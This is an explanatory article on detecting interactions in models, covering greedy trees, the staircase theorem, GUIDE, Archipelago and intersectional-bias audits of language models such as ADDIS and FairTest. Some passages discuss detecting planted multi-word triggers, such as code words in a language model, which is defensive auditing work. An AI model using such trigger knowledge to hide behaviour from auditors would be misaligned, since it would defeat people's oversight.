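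These figures assume that nothing else affects the output. If the output is a score that many other words also affect, or if the model samples its answers at random, the number of samples required grows as roughly 4^k instead of 2^k. This is because removing one part changes the average output by only 1/2^(k−1), and the sample needed to detect a difference against fixed noise grows with the inverse square of that difference. Tan and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds close to 4^k for greedy trees, which is about a million samples for ten parts and a trillion for twenty, ignoring constant factors. A search over all possible trees would need only about 2^k samples.

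The auditor can also mask fewer words. If each word stays with probability r, a k-part trigger survives with probability q = r^k, and the squared correlation between one part and the output becomes q(1 − r)/(r(1 − q)). With r = 0.9, a ten-part trigger survives in 35% of masks, and the corrected test needs about 280 masks instead of the 16,800 needed at r = 0.5. For twenty parts it needs about 1,070. These lighter masks help only if the trigger is already in the text, and they make redundancy harder to detect. If any one of ten words is enough to produce the output, the output changes only when all ten are missing, which happens in one of 1,024 masks at r = 0.5 and one in ten billion at r = 0.9.

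### The staircase theorem

Exclusive-or defeats a greedy search at any realistic sample size, while "both" only becomes expensive as parts are added. Tan and colleagues show that a single property separates these cases. To state it, code each input as 1 for on and −1 for off. Any function of such inputs is then a sum of products:

- "both" is ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂;
- "exactly one" is ½ − ½x₁x₂.

A function has the merged staircase property if you can order its products so that each adds at most one new input. "Both" has this property because its products can be ordered as x₁, x₂, x₁x₂, while the only product in "exactly one" is x₁x₂, which adds two inputs at once.

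| Function | Merged staircase? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | yes | each product adds one input |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | yes | only x₃ is new in the last product |
| x₁x₂x₃ | no | three inputs arrive together |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | no | x₃ and x₄ arrive together |

The theorem concerns d independent inputs, each on half the time, of which only a fixed number s matter. The number of samples CART needs to learn the function grows only as log d if the function has the property, but exponentially in d if it doesn't.

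For exclusive-or, the proof compares the real tree with one grown after deleting either x₁ or x₂ from the data. With either input deleted, the output is independent of every remaining input, so the tree splits at random. The real tree can differ only after it splits on x₁ or x₂ by chance. A path contains at most about log₂ n + 2 splits on average, so the chance that it includes either input is at most 2(log₂ n + 2)/(d − 1). For 400 queries and 1,000 inputs, this bound is about 2%. With 101 inputs and up to 8.4 million queries, the tree's expected squared error is at least half the variance of the output.

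The negative result covers any method that scores each input using only that input's values and the outputs in the node, whatever its stopping rule. This includes CHAID on yes/no inputs, where the chi-square test is such a score. Tan and colleagues extend the result to random forests, which average many greedy trees. A search over all trees can find the answer with only about 2^s log d samples, whether or not the property holds, but it usually takes too much computation to be practical.

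The positive result has an exception when terms cancel. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ has the property, but where x₁ is −1, the x₂ and x₁x₂ terms cancel and leave −1 + x₂x₃. That branch again contains an exclusive-or, now of x₂ and x₃. Such cancellations require the coefficients to match exactly, which almost never happens when they are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

The log d also omits large constants. A twenty-part trigger has the merged staircase property because its expansion includes a term for each input alone, but each of those terms has a weight of only 1/2^20.

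A main effect of exactly zero is also fragile. Tan and colleagues simulated the functions x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + 0.02x₁ with 10 to 50 inputs and 128 to 32,768 samples. For x₁x₂, the number of samples needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Adding 0.02x₁ removed that exponential growth, although the term accounts for just 0.04% of the variance. The term still takes many samples to detect, since a statistic of n × 0.0004 is below 1 with 2,048 samples and about 13 with 32,768. So even if a real model's exclusive-or is slightly unbalanced, an auditor may need a very large number of samples to find it.

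### What the parallel with neural networks implies

The property comes from research on neural networks. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) studied two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a few examples. In the limit of very wide networks and very small steps, a network can learn x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ from a number of samples proportional to d, but it cannot learn x₁x₂x₃ alone from that many. Any linear method needs on the order of d³ samples for either function.

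A small network can learn an interaction that a search testing one input at a time has almost no chance of finding, so an auditor can't rely on a greedy tree to find everything a network has learned. The result of Abbe and colleagues might suggest that networks and greedy trees have the same blind spots, but it covers only training that lasts for a number of steps proportional to d, and networks can learn more with other training schedules. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Glasgow that a two-layer network trained on small batches learns exclusive-or from roughly d samples, up to logarithmic factors. They also cite a proof by Kou and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent learns a product of k inputs from roughly d^(k−1) samples. A greedy tree needs exponentially many samples for both.

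Deeper networks can learn more of the interactions that a greedy search misses. In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) consider a function that starts with the pairs x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … and adds products of four inputs, then eight, up to all d. No input has a main effect. They prove that a network with about log d layers can learn this function efficiently by building each product from two shorter ones. They also prove that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot approximate it well if its width and weights are limited and its activation functions are sufficiently smooth. A chi-square search would find nothing at the top node, because flipping x₁ and x₂ together leaves every product unchanged, so the output has the same distribution whether x₁ is on or off.

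Ren and colleagues also assume independent, balanced inputs, and they train the network one layer at a time, which is not how developers usually train large models. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes exact accounts of staged learning in the nonlinear networks used in practice as an open problem. The theory shows that networks can learn interactions without a staircase, but it doesn't establish how common such interactions are in a given model. For language models, the available evidence comes from boosted trees fitted to masked inputs, which a later section covers.

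### Pair tests at each node: GUIDE

The obvious repair is to test pairs of inputs as well as single ones. GUIDE, a family of tree methods by Wei-Yin Loh, does this with ordinary chi-square tests. For classification, Loh (2009), in *Improving the precision of classification trees*, gives this procedure for a node with K inputs:

1. Test each input against the output at a level of 0.05/K. If any input passes, split on the strongest and skip the pair tests.
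2. Otherwise, test every pair at a level of 0.05/(K(K − 1)). The columns of the table are the combinations of the two inputs' values, so a pair of yes/no inputs has four columns.
3. If any pair passes, take the strongest and choose the first split by looking at the four groups that remain after splitting on both inputs.
4. If no pair passes, split on the input with the largest single statistic anyway. Cross-validation later prunes branches that do not help prediction.

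For the 400 exclusive-or queries, the table for x₁ and x₂ has eight cells, each with an expected count of 50 and an observed count of 0 or 100. The statistic is 400, with three degrees of freedom. It always equals the number of queries because the pair completely determines the output. Even with 1,000 inputs, the threshold is about 37, so 40 queries would be enough to detect the pair. No greedy tree could reliably find it, even with millions of queries.

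The two-level search in step 3 matters most for numerical inputs. Loh's example is a square divided into four smaller squares, with one class on each diagonal. CRUISE, the earlier method that tests pairs, can identify the two inputs, but it then looks for the best cut on one of them alone. No single cut separates the classes, so CRUISE will probably need many extra splits. The two-level search judges the cut by the four final groups, so it finds the centre of the square directly.

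An input's appearance in a GUIDE tree is not evidence in itself, because step 4 splits even when no result is significant. The pair test's null hypothesis is still "no association" between the output and the two inputs jointly. Two inputs with separate, additive effects can violate it too, so the auditor would need to follow up with a test for an interaction. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the pair tests add at most 2.5 percentage points to the 5% family-wise error rate of the single tests at that node.

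The pair tests need no extra queries, but they need more computation. With 1,000 inputs, a node may require 499,500 pair tables on top of the 1,000 single-input ones. Skipping the pair tests when a single input passes its test saves much of this work. It also avoids a problem in CRUISE, where the pair tests crowd out single inputs.

The same rule is the first reason GUIDE can miss an interaction. Suppose a lending model has strong main effects for income, debt and employment, plus an exclusive-or between two other inputs. GUIDE runs no pair tests at any node where one of the three main effects is still significant. A tree with three levels of splits could split only on income, debt and employment and never test the pair. A deeper tree could still find the interaction, since the pair test needs few cases.

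GUIDE also misses exclusive-or among three inputs, where the model outputs yes if an odd number of them are on. As with the product of three inputs in the first section, the effects cancel in every pair table, and *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) proves that no effect appears until all three inputs are fixed. Testing triples would solve this case, but testing products of up to k inputs takes about n × d^k operations per split, according to Tan and colleagues, and would still miss a product of k + 1 inputs.

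### Four queries per pair: Archipelago

A pair table averages over all the other inputs, which is how the effects in three-way exclusive-or cancel. The four-query contrast from the first section,

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0),

avoids this by holding the other inputs still. It is −2 for "exactly one" and 1 for "both". In three-way exclusive-or, it is −2 when the third input is off and 2 when it is on. These average to zero, but either contrast alone reveals the interaction.

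*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses this contrast in a method called Archipelago. The method starts from a particular input, such as a sentence, and a neutral baseline, such as the same sentence with every word blanked out. For each pair of words, it computes the contrast once with all the other words in place and once with all of them blanked out. It then averages the squares of the two results, so that opposite signs cannot cancel.

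Joint triggers are best tested in the full sentence. If it contains a twenty-part trigger, removing any part switches the output off, so the contrast for any two parts is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, however many parts the trigger has. The blank setting is better for redundant words. If any one of three words is enough to switch the output on, removing two from the full sentence changes nothing, but adding two to the blank one gives a contrast of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

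Tsang and colleagues tested Archipelago on artificial functions of 40 inputs, one of which combined main effects with two overlapping twenty-part triggers. On that function, Archipelago had an AUC (the probability of ranking an interacting pair above a non-interacting one) of 1.0. Two-way analysis of variance, a classical test for interactions, scored 0.51, no better than chance. Half-on masks would rarely set off such a trigger, so a corrected chi-square test would need about 11 million of them to detect one of its parts. Archipelago needs 1,642 queries for 40 inputs. However, the test functions suited the two settings that Archipelago checks, and analysis of variance also scored 1.0 on simple sums of products.

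Archipelago can miss rules that require some words to be present and others absent. Suppose a model reacts only when three words are present and three others are missing, and the auditor starts from a sentence with all six. Removing any two words from the full sentence leaves at least one forbidden word in place, and restoring any two to a fully blanked sentence leaves at least one required word missing. The model therefore never reacts, and every contrast is zero in both settings. Tsang and colleagues explicitly assume that such mixed interactions among more than three inputs do not occur, since a blank should not have a special meaning in combination with real words. When they tested the method with more settings on a sentiment model and an image classifier, the list of top pairs changed little from the third setting on. This supports the assumption for the strongest pairs in those models,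 but a rare mixed rule could easily stay off the list.

The method also finds only interactions that are active around the chosen sentence or its baseline. It misses any trigger made of words that the sentence does not contain, so the auditor has to choose the starting sentences well.

Archipelago forms larger groups by merging interacting pairs that share an input. This works for a single trigger because all its pairs interact. But it would merge the two overlapping triggers in the test into one group of thirty inputs, although neither trigger has more than twenty. The auditor can use the group to narrow the search but needs further queries to determine the order of each interaction.

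Archipelago ranks feature pairs without testing a null hypothesis or providing a false discovery rate. The user decides how many pairs to keep, for example three per sentence in the published illustrations. Nearly every pair may have a nonzero contrast, because a neural network's outputs are rarely exactly additive.

The number of queries grows with the square of the number of inputs. Two settings take 2,552 queries for 50 inputs and about a million for 1,000, and the auditor has to repeat this for every sentence. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, including planted rules that fire on code words such as "velvet" and "cobalt", either when both are present or when any one is. It reduces the number of queries by computing pair interactions only among the five top-ranked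 words, which takes 2⁵ = 32 queries, one for each combination of the five.

This shortcut depends on how the auditor ranks the words. In one of Delaunay's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.987 that a stroke patient needed immediate care. The description contained several signs of a stroke, so removing any single word changed the probability by less than 0.01. A ranking based on these changes put "glasses" among the top five. KernelSHAP, which estimates each word's average contribution over many masks, ranked the stroke symptoms much higher. But averaging fails for exclusive-or, where adding either word raises the output by 1 if the other is absent and lowers it by 1 if the other is present. Each word's average contribution is zero, so the auditor could drop both before testing any pairs.

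## Language models audited for intersectional bias: a test of the wrong hypothesis

A greedy search misses some interactions and can also show one that does not exist. Suppose a model outputs yes at the following rates for two on/off inputs.

| | x₂ off | x₂ on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ off | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| x₁ on | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

In both rows, turning x₂ on adds 20 percentage points to the rate of yes answers and multiplies the odds of a yes by 2.67, so the inputs do not interact on either the rate or the log-odds scale. With 200 queries per cell that match these rates exactly, CHAID splits first on x₁, whose chi-square statistic is 128, against 32 for x₂. It then splits on x₂ in both branches, with a statistic of 19 in each. The tree correctly shows the same change on both sides.

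Now suppose the auditor has only 30 queries per cell with x₁ on. The rates are the same as before, and the statistic for x₂ is still 19 in the branch with x₁ off. In the branch with x₁ on it is 2.9, below the threshold of 3.84, so CHAID stops there. A reader of this tree would conclude that x₂ matters only when x₁ is off.

This also happens when the branches are equally large. If the auditor draws 50 random queries per cell, x₂ has about a 59% chance of passing the test in each branch, so it passes in exactly one branch in nearly half of all audits.

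*On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases* (Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues, 2014) describes the ideal tree for two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that have only main effects. After a first split on x₁, both branches split on x₂, with the same effect in each. Any other pattern suggests an interaction, such as branches that split on different inputs or a branch that does not split at all. But the ideal pattern is extremely rare in finite samples, so a tree almost always appears to contain interactions. Random forests make this worse, because each split considers only a random subset of the inputs and x₂ may not be available in both branches. Boulesteix and colleagues knew of no standard way to tell real interactions from chance by inspecting the trees of a forest.

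### Association and interaction as null hypotheses

In each branch, CHAID tests the null hypothesis that x₂ has no association with the output in that node, whereas a test for an interaction has the null hypothesis that x₂ has the same effect in both nodes. Rejecting the hypothesis of no association in one node but not in the other is weak evidence that the effects differ.

A direct test compares the two effects. In the lopsided tree, both are 20 points, so the difference is zero. Its standard error is 12.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −24 to 24 points. The data show no sign of an interaction, but they are too few to rule out a large one.

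Interactions generally need more data than main effects. With equal cells and similar variances, the difference between two effects has twice the standard error of their average. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes about four times as many cases as detecting the main effect, and detecting an interaction half that size takes about 16 times as many.

No Bonferroni multiplier can fix the tree, because it changes only how much evidence of association CHAID requires. A stricter threshold can even create the false pattern. With 200 queries per cell in one branch and 100 in the other, the chi-square statistics for x₂ are 19 and 9.5, and both pass an uncorrected test. Correcting for 50 inputs raises the threshold to 10.8, so only the larger branch splits on x₂.

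Researchers often make this mistake without using trees. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (2021) looked at how biologists test whether a treatment affects males and females differently. Only 29% of the analyses tested for an interaction. In the others, researchers most often noted that the effect was significant in one sex but not in the other. Such a difference in significance can mean very little. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* (2022) gives the example of p-values of 0.009 and 0.011, which fall on opposite sides of a 1% significance level.

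An auditor can avoid the error by using CHAID only to suggest interactions and then testing each one directly on new queries. The next section covers two other tree methods that search for changes in an effect from the start.

### The standard criterion in audits of language models

Audits for intersectional bias are meant to detect interactions, where a model treats people with two or more marginalised identities differently from what each identity would predict on its own. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) found that many such audits use a criterion that main effects can satisfy without any interaction. These audits flag a combination of two identities if the model's answers about it lie further from the average than its answers about either identity alone.

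The additive table above shows the problem. The overall rate is 50%. The rate is 70% when x₁ is on and 60% when x₂ is on, which is 20 and 10 points above the overall rate. With both on, the rate is 80%, or 30 points above. The criterion flags this combination even though the 30-point difference is exactly the sum of the two separate differences. It also flags the combination with both inputs off, for the same reason.

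With several answers per person, the criterion compares the lengths of the shifts. Suppose one identity shifts the first answer by 3 and another shifts the second answer by 4. Together they shift the answers by (3, 4), which has length 5. This is longer than either shift alone, so the criterion again flags a combination in which nothing interacts. An additive combination goes unflagged only if the two shifts point against each other strongly enough. This is uncommon with many answers, because most pairs of directions are then close to perpendicular.

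To measure how often the criterion fails, Rahul and colleagues wrote descriptions of 10,000 invented Indian people, or personas. Each persona had a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion, and caste or community. Each description placed the person in a short scene, such as a queue at a ferry landing. A language model then rated the person on 82 statements from five questionnaires, such as "This person is the life of the party". The ratings yielded nine scores, including extraversion, empathic concern and anxiety.

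Rahul and colleagues assigned the attributes independently of one another, except that religion depends on caste. Like a factorial design, this prevents correlation between attributes from being mistaken for interaction. Boulesteix and colleagues illustrate that mistake with hospitals. Clean floors may go with correct assessments of fetal health because well-run hospitals have both clean floors and trained staff, but clean floors and trained staff are only correlated and do not interact.

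The six attributes form 971 pairs of values. Excluding pairs that combine caste with religion, and another 47 that fewer than 50 personas share, leaves 738 to test. Rahul and colleagues audited 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, plus DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which they queried through its developer's interface.

### Why shuffling identities is the wrong test

An auditor might try to fix the criterion with a permutation test. They would shuffle the identities among the personas many times and flag a combination only if its excess over the single identities is larger than the shuffled data would produce by chance.

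Shuffling removes every relationship between identity and the answers, including the main effects, so the null hypothesis becomes "identity has no effect at all". Main effects alone give most combinations a positive excess, and the shuffled data have no main effects to match it. A combination can therefore pass the test without any interaction.

Rahul and colleagues tried this on 150 datasets that they built from real answers to have main effects but no interactions. The criterion with the shuffle test flagged at least one combination in every dataset, and 66.1 per dataset on average.

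Geneticists meet the same problem when they test whether two genes act together. *Discovering Pair-Wise Genetic Interactions* (2014) notes that an effect of one marker is enough to reject the null hypothesis that "neither marker has an effect and they do not interact". *AprioriGWAS, a New Pattern Mining Strategy for Detecting Genetic Variants* (2014) reports earlier findings that ordinary permutation is not a valid test for interactions between genes.

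Shuffling only one attribute does not solve the problem. If the auditor shuffles sexual orientation among personas of the same gender identity, the main effect of gender identity remains but the main effect of orientation disappears. The test needs data that keep both main effects and remove only the interaction.

### A test that keeps the main effects

If the auditor knew the true main effects, the solution would be simple. As Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, explain, subtracting them would leave pure noise under the null hypothesis, and the auditor could shuffle that noise freely. In practice the auditor has to estimate the main effects, so the remainders only approximate the noise. The method of Rahul and colleagues, called ADDIS, uses this approximation. It works as follows:

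1. Fit an additive model to the answers, with one shift for each value of each of the six attributes. This divides every persona's answers into a fitted part and a residual, which is whatever the additive model cannot explain.
2. For each combination, measure the distance between the average answers about its personas and the answers the additive model predicts for them. This distance replaces the excess.
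3. Build 2,000 null datasets. In each one, keep every persona's fitted part, reverse the sign of its residual with probability ½, and add the two together again. Then refit the additive model and recompute all 738 distances.
4. Put the distances on a common scale, since small combinations vary more by chance than large ones.
5. Record the largest scaled distance in each null dataset. Flag a combination only if its own scaled distance is larger than 95% of these maxima.

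Step 1 uses all six attributes because a combination might by chance contain unusually many poor personas. If the model included only the two attributes of interest, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction.

An interaction pushes the residuals of a combination in one direction, and the random sign changes in step 3 cancel that push. Suppose 100 personas share a combination, and the interaction raises their anxiety scores by half a standard deviation of the noise. Their residuals then average about 0.5 standard deviations. After the sign changes, the average is zero, give or take 0.11, so the observed 0.5 stands out clearly. The main effects remain because they are in the fitted part, which the sign changes do not change.

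Step 5 corrects for the whole search. If no combination interacts, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the 738 passes, so the rule controls the family-wise error rate. CHAID's multiplier covers only the groupings of one input at one node. The rule also accounts for the overlap between combinations that share a value, because the null datasets contain the same overlap.

The test assumes that the residuals of different personas are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Rahul and colleagues checked its error rate on models from five families, using 500 datasets without interactions for each setting. ADDIS flagged something in 2.6% to 7.0% of the datasets, close to the intended 5%.

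The additive model can be a neural network instead of a linear regression. *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning* (2022) trains a network that can only add the effects of genes, then shuffles the network's residuals and adds them back to its predictions to create null datasets.

An auditor could check a CHAID tree on the same principle by fitting an additive model, drawing new yes/no outputs at the rates it predicts and growing the tree again. New outputs have to be drawn because reversing the sign of a residual does not produce a valid yes/no output. For the lopsided tree above, about 60% of the new trees would also split on x₂ only where x₁ is off, so the pattern is no evidence of an interaction.

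### False flags and missed interactions

The table shows the results for the criterion and ADDIS on the nine scores. The false flags come from the datasets with no interactions. To measure recall, the share of real interactions that a method finds, Rahul and colleagues planted interactions with a size of one standard deviation of the noise. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| Measure | Null datasets | False flags per dataset | Recall | Precision |
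|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over single identities | Shuffled identities | 66.1 | 48% | 0.06 |
| Excess over single identities | Reversed residuals | 0.03 | 32% | 0.99 |
| Distance from additive prediction (ADDIS) | Reversed residuals | 0.09 | 84% | 0.99 |

Correcting the null hypothesis removes nearly all the false flags, even with the old measure. But the excess still misses two thirds of the interactions, because it compares only distances from the average. For example, the combination with a shift of (3, 4) has length 5. An interaction of size 1 in the same direction increases the length to 6. An interaction of the same size at a right angle to the shift increases it only to 5.1, so the excess barely changes. The distance from the additive prediction is 1 in both cases. When Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of 0.8 standard deviations at a right angle, the excess found 35%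 of them and ADDIS found 97%.

The 84% is somewhat inflated because Rahul and colleagues planted a pattern that ADDIS had found in real answers, and so one of a kind it detects well. When an interaction affects only one questionnaire item, ADDIS averages that item with many unaffected ones and finds only 53% of such interactions. A regression with an interaction term for each item finds 97%, but about half of its flags are wrong.

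The same regression also does well on the planted pattern. With standard errors that allow the noise to differ between combinations, it finds 76% of the interactions and makes about as many errors as ADDIS. An auditor can use another method, provided it tests for departure from additivity and keeps its error rate under control on data without interactions.

### Interactions in the models' answers

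On the real answers of the 13 open models, the standard criterion with the shuffle test flags an average of 7.1% of the 738 combinations, or about 52 per model. This is fewer than the 66.1 it flagged in data with no interactions, so the count alone is not evidence of intersectional bias. ADDIS flags 3.0%, or 22 per model. Only about nine combinations per model appear on both lists.

A third of the flags from ADDIS combine gender identity with sexual orientation, although only 12 of the 738 combinations do so. "Transgender person" interacts with "queer" and with "heterosexual" in all 13 models, and "man" interacts with "queer" in 12.

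These three findings are not independent, because a strong interaction in one combination leaves residuals in others that share a value with it. In the first section's table, for example, altering one cell changed all six remainders. When Rahul and colleagues added a separate term for queer transgender personas to the additive model, "man" with "queer" remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models. The reverse did not happen, so the combination of "transgender person" and "queer" is more likely to be the source.

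The effects on individual scores are small. A typical model gives a queer transgender persona 0.28 fewer points on an anxiety scale from 0 to 21 than expected from the two labels separately. The direction of the effect depends on the prompt's wording. Of the 12 models tested with other prompts, seven gave a lower anxiety score than expected under the original wording, five did under one rewording, and only one did under the other. The evidence that these labels interact is much stronger than the evidence that the combination makes a model rate someone as less anxious.

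Weaker findings need even more caution. When Rahul and colleagues repeated the audit of five models with 5,000 new personas, about half of the flagged combinations were significant again. The new sample was half as large, so some real interactions probably failed to reach significance. Assigning attributes independently also produced contradictory personas, such as men described as lesbian, and an interaction found in those cases may be a reaction to the contradiction.

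The scenes affect the answers more than identity does, and leaving them out of the additive model can raise the family-wise error rate to 23.5% for one language model. Including them brings the rate back to near 5%, and nearly all the flagged combinations remain flagged.

### Changing two labels and nothing else

Rahul and colleagues could query the models, so they did not have to rely on averages over different personas. They also took individual personas and changed only two labels, describing each persona as a man or a transgender person and as heterosexual or queer. The four resulting versions are enough to compute the contrast that Archipelago uses for pairs of words.

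For comparison, they used two small changes that they did not expect to interact, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class. The sizes below are medians over the 13 open models.

| Labels changed | Size of interaction | Models in which it exceeds the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 |
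| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle class to upper middle class (comparison) | 0.47 | |

The contrast confirms the interaction between "transgender person" and "queer" in every model and reveals one between caste and class that the larger audit missed. With 31 castes and communities and six classes, that audit's 10,000 personas leave about 54 for each combination, compared with more than 800 for each combination of gender identity and orientation. An auditor who ran only the larger audit might have reported that caste and class do not interact.

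The comparison between neighbouring ages and classes is useful because its interaction is small but not zero, and would become statistically significant with enough personas. The auditor can require other interactions to be larger than this one, which sets a minimum size based on the model's own behaviour.

### The output scale

All these tests define an interaction as a departure from a sum, so their results depend on the scale of the output, as in the first section's example of doubling. Changing the scale can even reverse the conclusion. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a company that offers mentoring to reduce resignations. Mentoring lowers the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among staff on site.

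| Scale | Reduction, remote | Reduction, on site | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 3.4 | 13.9 | On site |
| Relative to the original rate | 76% | 30% | Remote |
| Log-odds | 1.46 | 0.59 | Remote |

All three rows are correct. Rohrer and Arslan argue that the choice of scale should depend on the decision. If the company wants to prevent as many resignations as possible with a limited number of mentors, percentage points are the right scale. For the same reason, they suit an auditor who wants to know how many people an interaction in a lending model affects.

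*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) builds on the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus's 1978 distinction between interactions that a change of scale can remove and those it cannot. If an input raises the output in one group and lowers it in another, no transformation that preserves the order of the outputs can make the effects equal. This is a crossover interaction, and exclusive-or is an example. Interactions without a crossover are generally removable, meaning that some order-preserving transformation makes them disappear. The mentoring example is of this kind. An auditor who reports a removable interaction should therefore name the scale and, where several are reasonable, check the result on each.

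Rounding is a change of scale that can create interactions in a model's answers even when its hidden scores are additive. Rahul and colleagues give the example of a hidden score of 2.2 that the model rounds to a whole number. Two identities each add 0.2. Either one alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3.

ADDIS flagged at least one combination as interacting in 40% of datasets with additive hidden scores and rounded answers. Excluding the combinations in which rounding alone should produce a detectable interaction reduces this to 20%, still four times the intended rate. To check whether the test was at fault, Rahul and colleagues kept the rounded noise but made the expected answers exactly additive, and the rate fell to 4.7%. The test therefore works on rounded answers, and the extra flags come from real interactions created by rounding.

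For the combination of "transgender person" and "queer", the effects on anxiety and depression have the same direction when statistical models treat the answers as ordered categories instead of numbers, so rounding is unlikely to explain them. A weaker finding on a five-point scale needs the same check.

Cut-offs have the same effect on yes/no decisions. Suppose a lender's model gives one point for owning a home and one for a permanent job, and approves applicants who have both points. The score is a simple sum, but the approvals follow the "both" rule from the previous section. An auditor who sees only the approvals cannot tell whether the model adds up points or looks for the combination, but could tell if the lender disclosed the score. The interaction in the approvals is real either way, and it is what applicants experience.

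HInter, a method for testing language models, reports a hidden failure if changing two identity words alters the answer while changing either one alone does not. Main effects and a cut-off alone can produce this result. Rahul and colleagues found that HInter's rule flagged every pair of label changes in every model, including the comparison with neighbouring ages and classes, and nearly every item in simulated additive data.

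### Pairs that belong to triples

An interaction flagged between two identities may also come from a third. If a model's output shifts only for queer transgender senior citizens, the average for all queer transgender personas shifts too. Senior citizens make up about a fifth of that group, so a shift of one standard deviation for them moves the group's average by at most about 0.2 standard deviations. When Rahul and colleagues planted interactions among three identities, ADDIS flagged only the three pairs of those identities, and only when the planted interactions were large.

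To find out whether age matters here, the auditor has to repeat the four-version contrast separately for adults and senior citizens. When the effects cancel, as in three-way exclusive-or, ADDIS gives the auditor no reason to do this, no matter how large the sample is.

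## Two tree searches built to audit models: FairTest and GADGET

The audits in the previous section tested combinations of labels that the auditor listed in advance. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) is a program that searches for the affected groups. The user supplies a table that lists each person's output from the application, a protected attribute such as race or income, and contextual attributes such as state, age or occupation. FairTest grows a tree on the contextual attributes to find groups in which the output is strongly associated with the protected attribute. It can also search for groups in which the model's error is associated with that attribute.

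At each node, the program does the following:

1. It divides the people by each contextual attribute in turn, with one branch for each category or two branches on either side of a cut-off.
2. It measures the association between the protected attribute and the output in every branch.
3. It discards an attribute unless at least one of its branches shows a stronger association than the node as a whole.
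4. It scores each remaining attribute by the plain average of the associations in its branches. It splits on the attribute with the highest score, provided that score is higher than the node's own association.

The default limits are five levels and at least 100 people per group.

FairTest measures the association between categorical variables by mutual information, which is zero when the variables are independent. Multiplying mutual information by twice the number of cases gives the likelihood-ratio chi-square statistic, which is closely related to the statistic in the earlier examples. FairTest's measure is therefore much like CHAID's. However, CHAID splits on the input most strongly associated with the output, while FairTest splits on the attribute that most strengthens the association between the output and a different attribute.

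FairTest can therefore find an exclusive-or that CHAID misses, if one of the two inputs is the protected attribute. Splitting on the other input raises the association from zero to its maximum in both branches, so that input gets the highest possible score. FairTest still misses an exclusive-or among three inputs, because one split leaves the association at zero.

### Staples' prices

In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the office retailer Staples often gave online discounts to customers within about 20 miles of a rival's store. Poorer customers tended to live further from rivals' stores and so paid more. Tramèr and colleagues simulated a similar rule on US census data for 988,871 people. They grew the tree on half of the data and tested its groups on the other half. The table shows how many people in the test half paid the higher price, with low and high income divided at $50,000.

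| Group | People | Low income | High income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 494,436 | 6.13% | 5.66% | 0.47 points |
| White people in California | 23,532 | 7.85% | 4.37% | 3.48 points |
| Black men in New York | 2,198 | 4.15% | 0.85% | 3.30 points |

All three differences are significant. Even the difference of 0.47 points has a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, because the sample is so large.

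The null hypothesis in each group is "no association between income and price", so rejecting it does not show an interaction. FairTest lists a group only if its association is stronger than in the larger groups that contain it, but it does not test whether the excess could be due to chance. The published counts are enough to test this. The difference between low and high incomes is 3.48 percentage points among white Californians and 0.33 among everyone else, a gap of almost nine standard errors. For black men in New York, the corresponding gap is 4.4 standard errors, which remains significant after correcting for all 224 groups the tree proposed. Both are therefore interactions on the percentage-point scale.

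The pricing rule used only the customer's location, so neither is an interaction inside the rule. The pattern comes from where people of different incomes live, which varies by state and race. An auditor who changed a customer's income and left the address alone would see no change in price. FairTest shows which people a model affects, but an auditor has to change inputs independently to find out which ones the model combines. Tramèr and colleagues point out, however, that invented profiles would miss the harm to poorer customers unless they reproduced the link between income and location.

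### FairTest's correction

Of the 224 groups, 100 were significant in the test half. FairTest removed those whose association was no stronger than that of a larger group and reported the remaining 21. It corrects for multiple testing with the Holm–Bonferroni procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of groups, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. This procedure gives the same protection as the ordinary Bonferroni correction and never rejects fewer hypotheses. With 224 groups, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0002 to be significant.

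FairTest counts only the groups in the finished tree when it sets the multiplier. It may have tried thousands of splits to find those groups, but the splits don't need to be counted because the search didn't use the test half of the data.

The test half is especially important with this splitting rule because a plain average gives a branch of 100 people as much weight as one of 100,000, and mutual information tends to be larger in small groups by chance. FairTest scales the measure from 0 to 1. If 6% of people pay the higher price, an irrelevant yes/no attribute scores about 0.02 on average in a group of 100. The real association among white Californians scores only about 0.012, so a small group with no disparity could easily rank above white Californians on the data that grew the tree.

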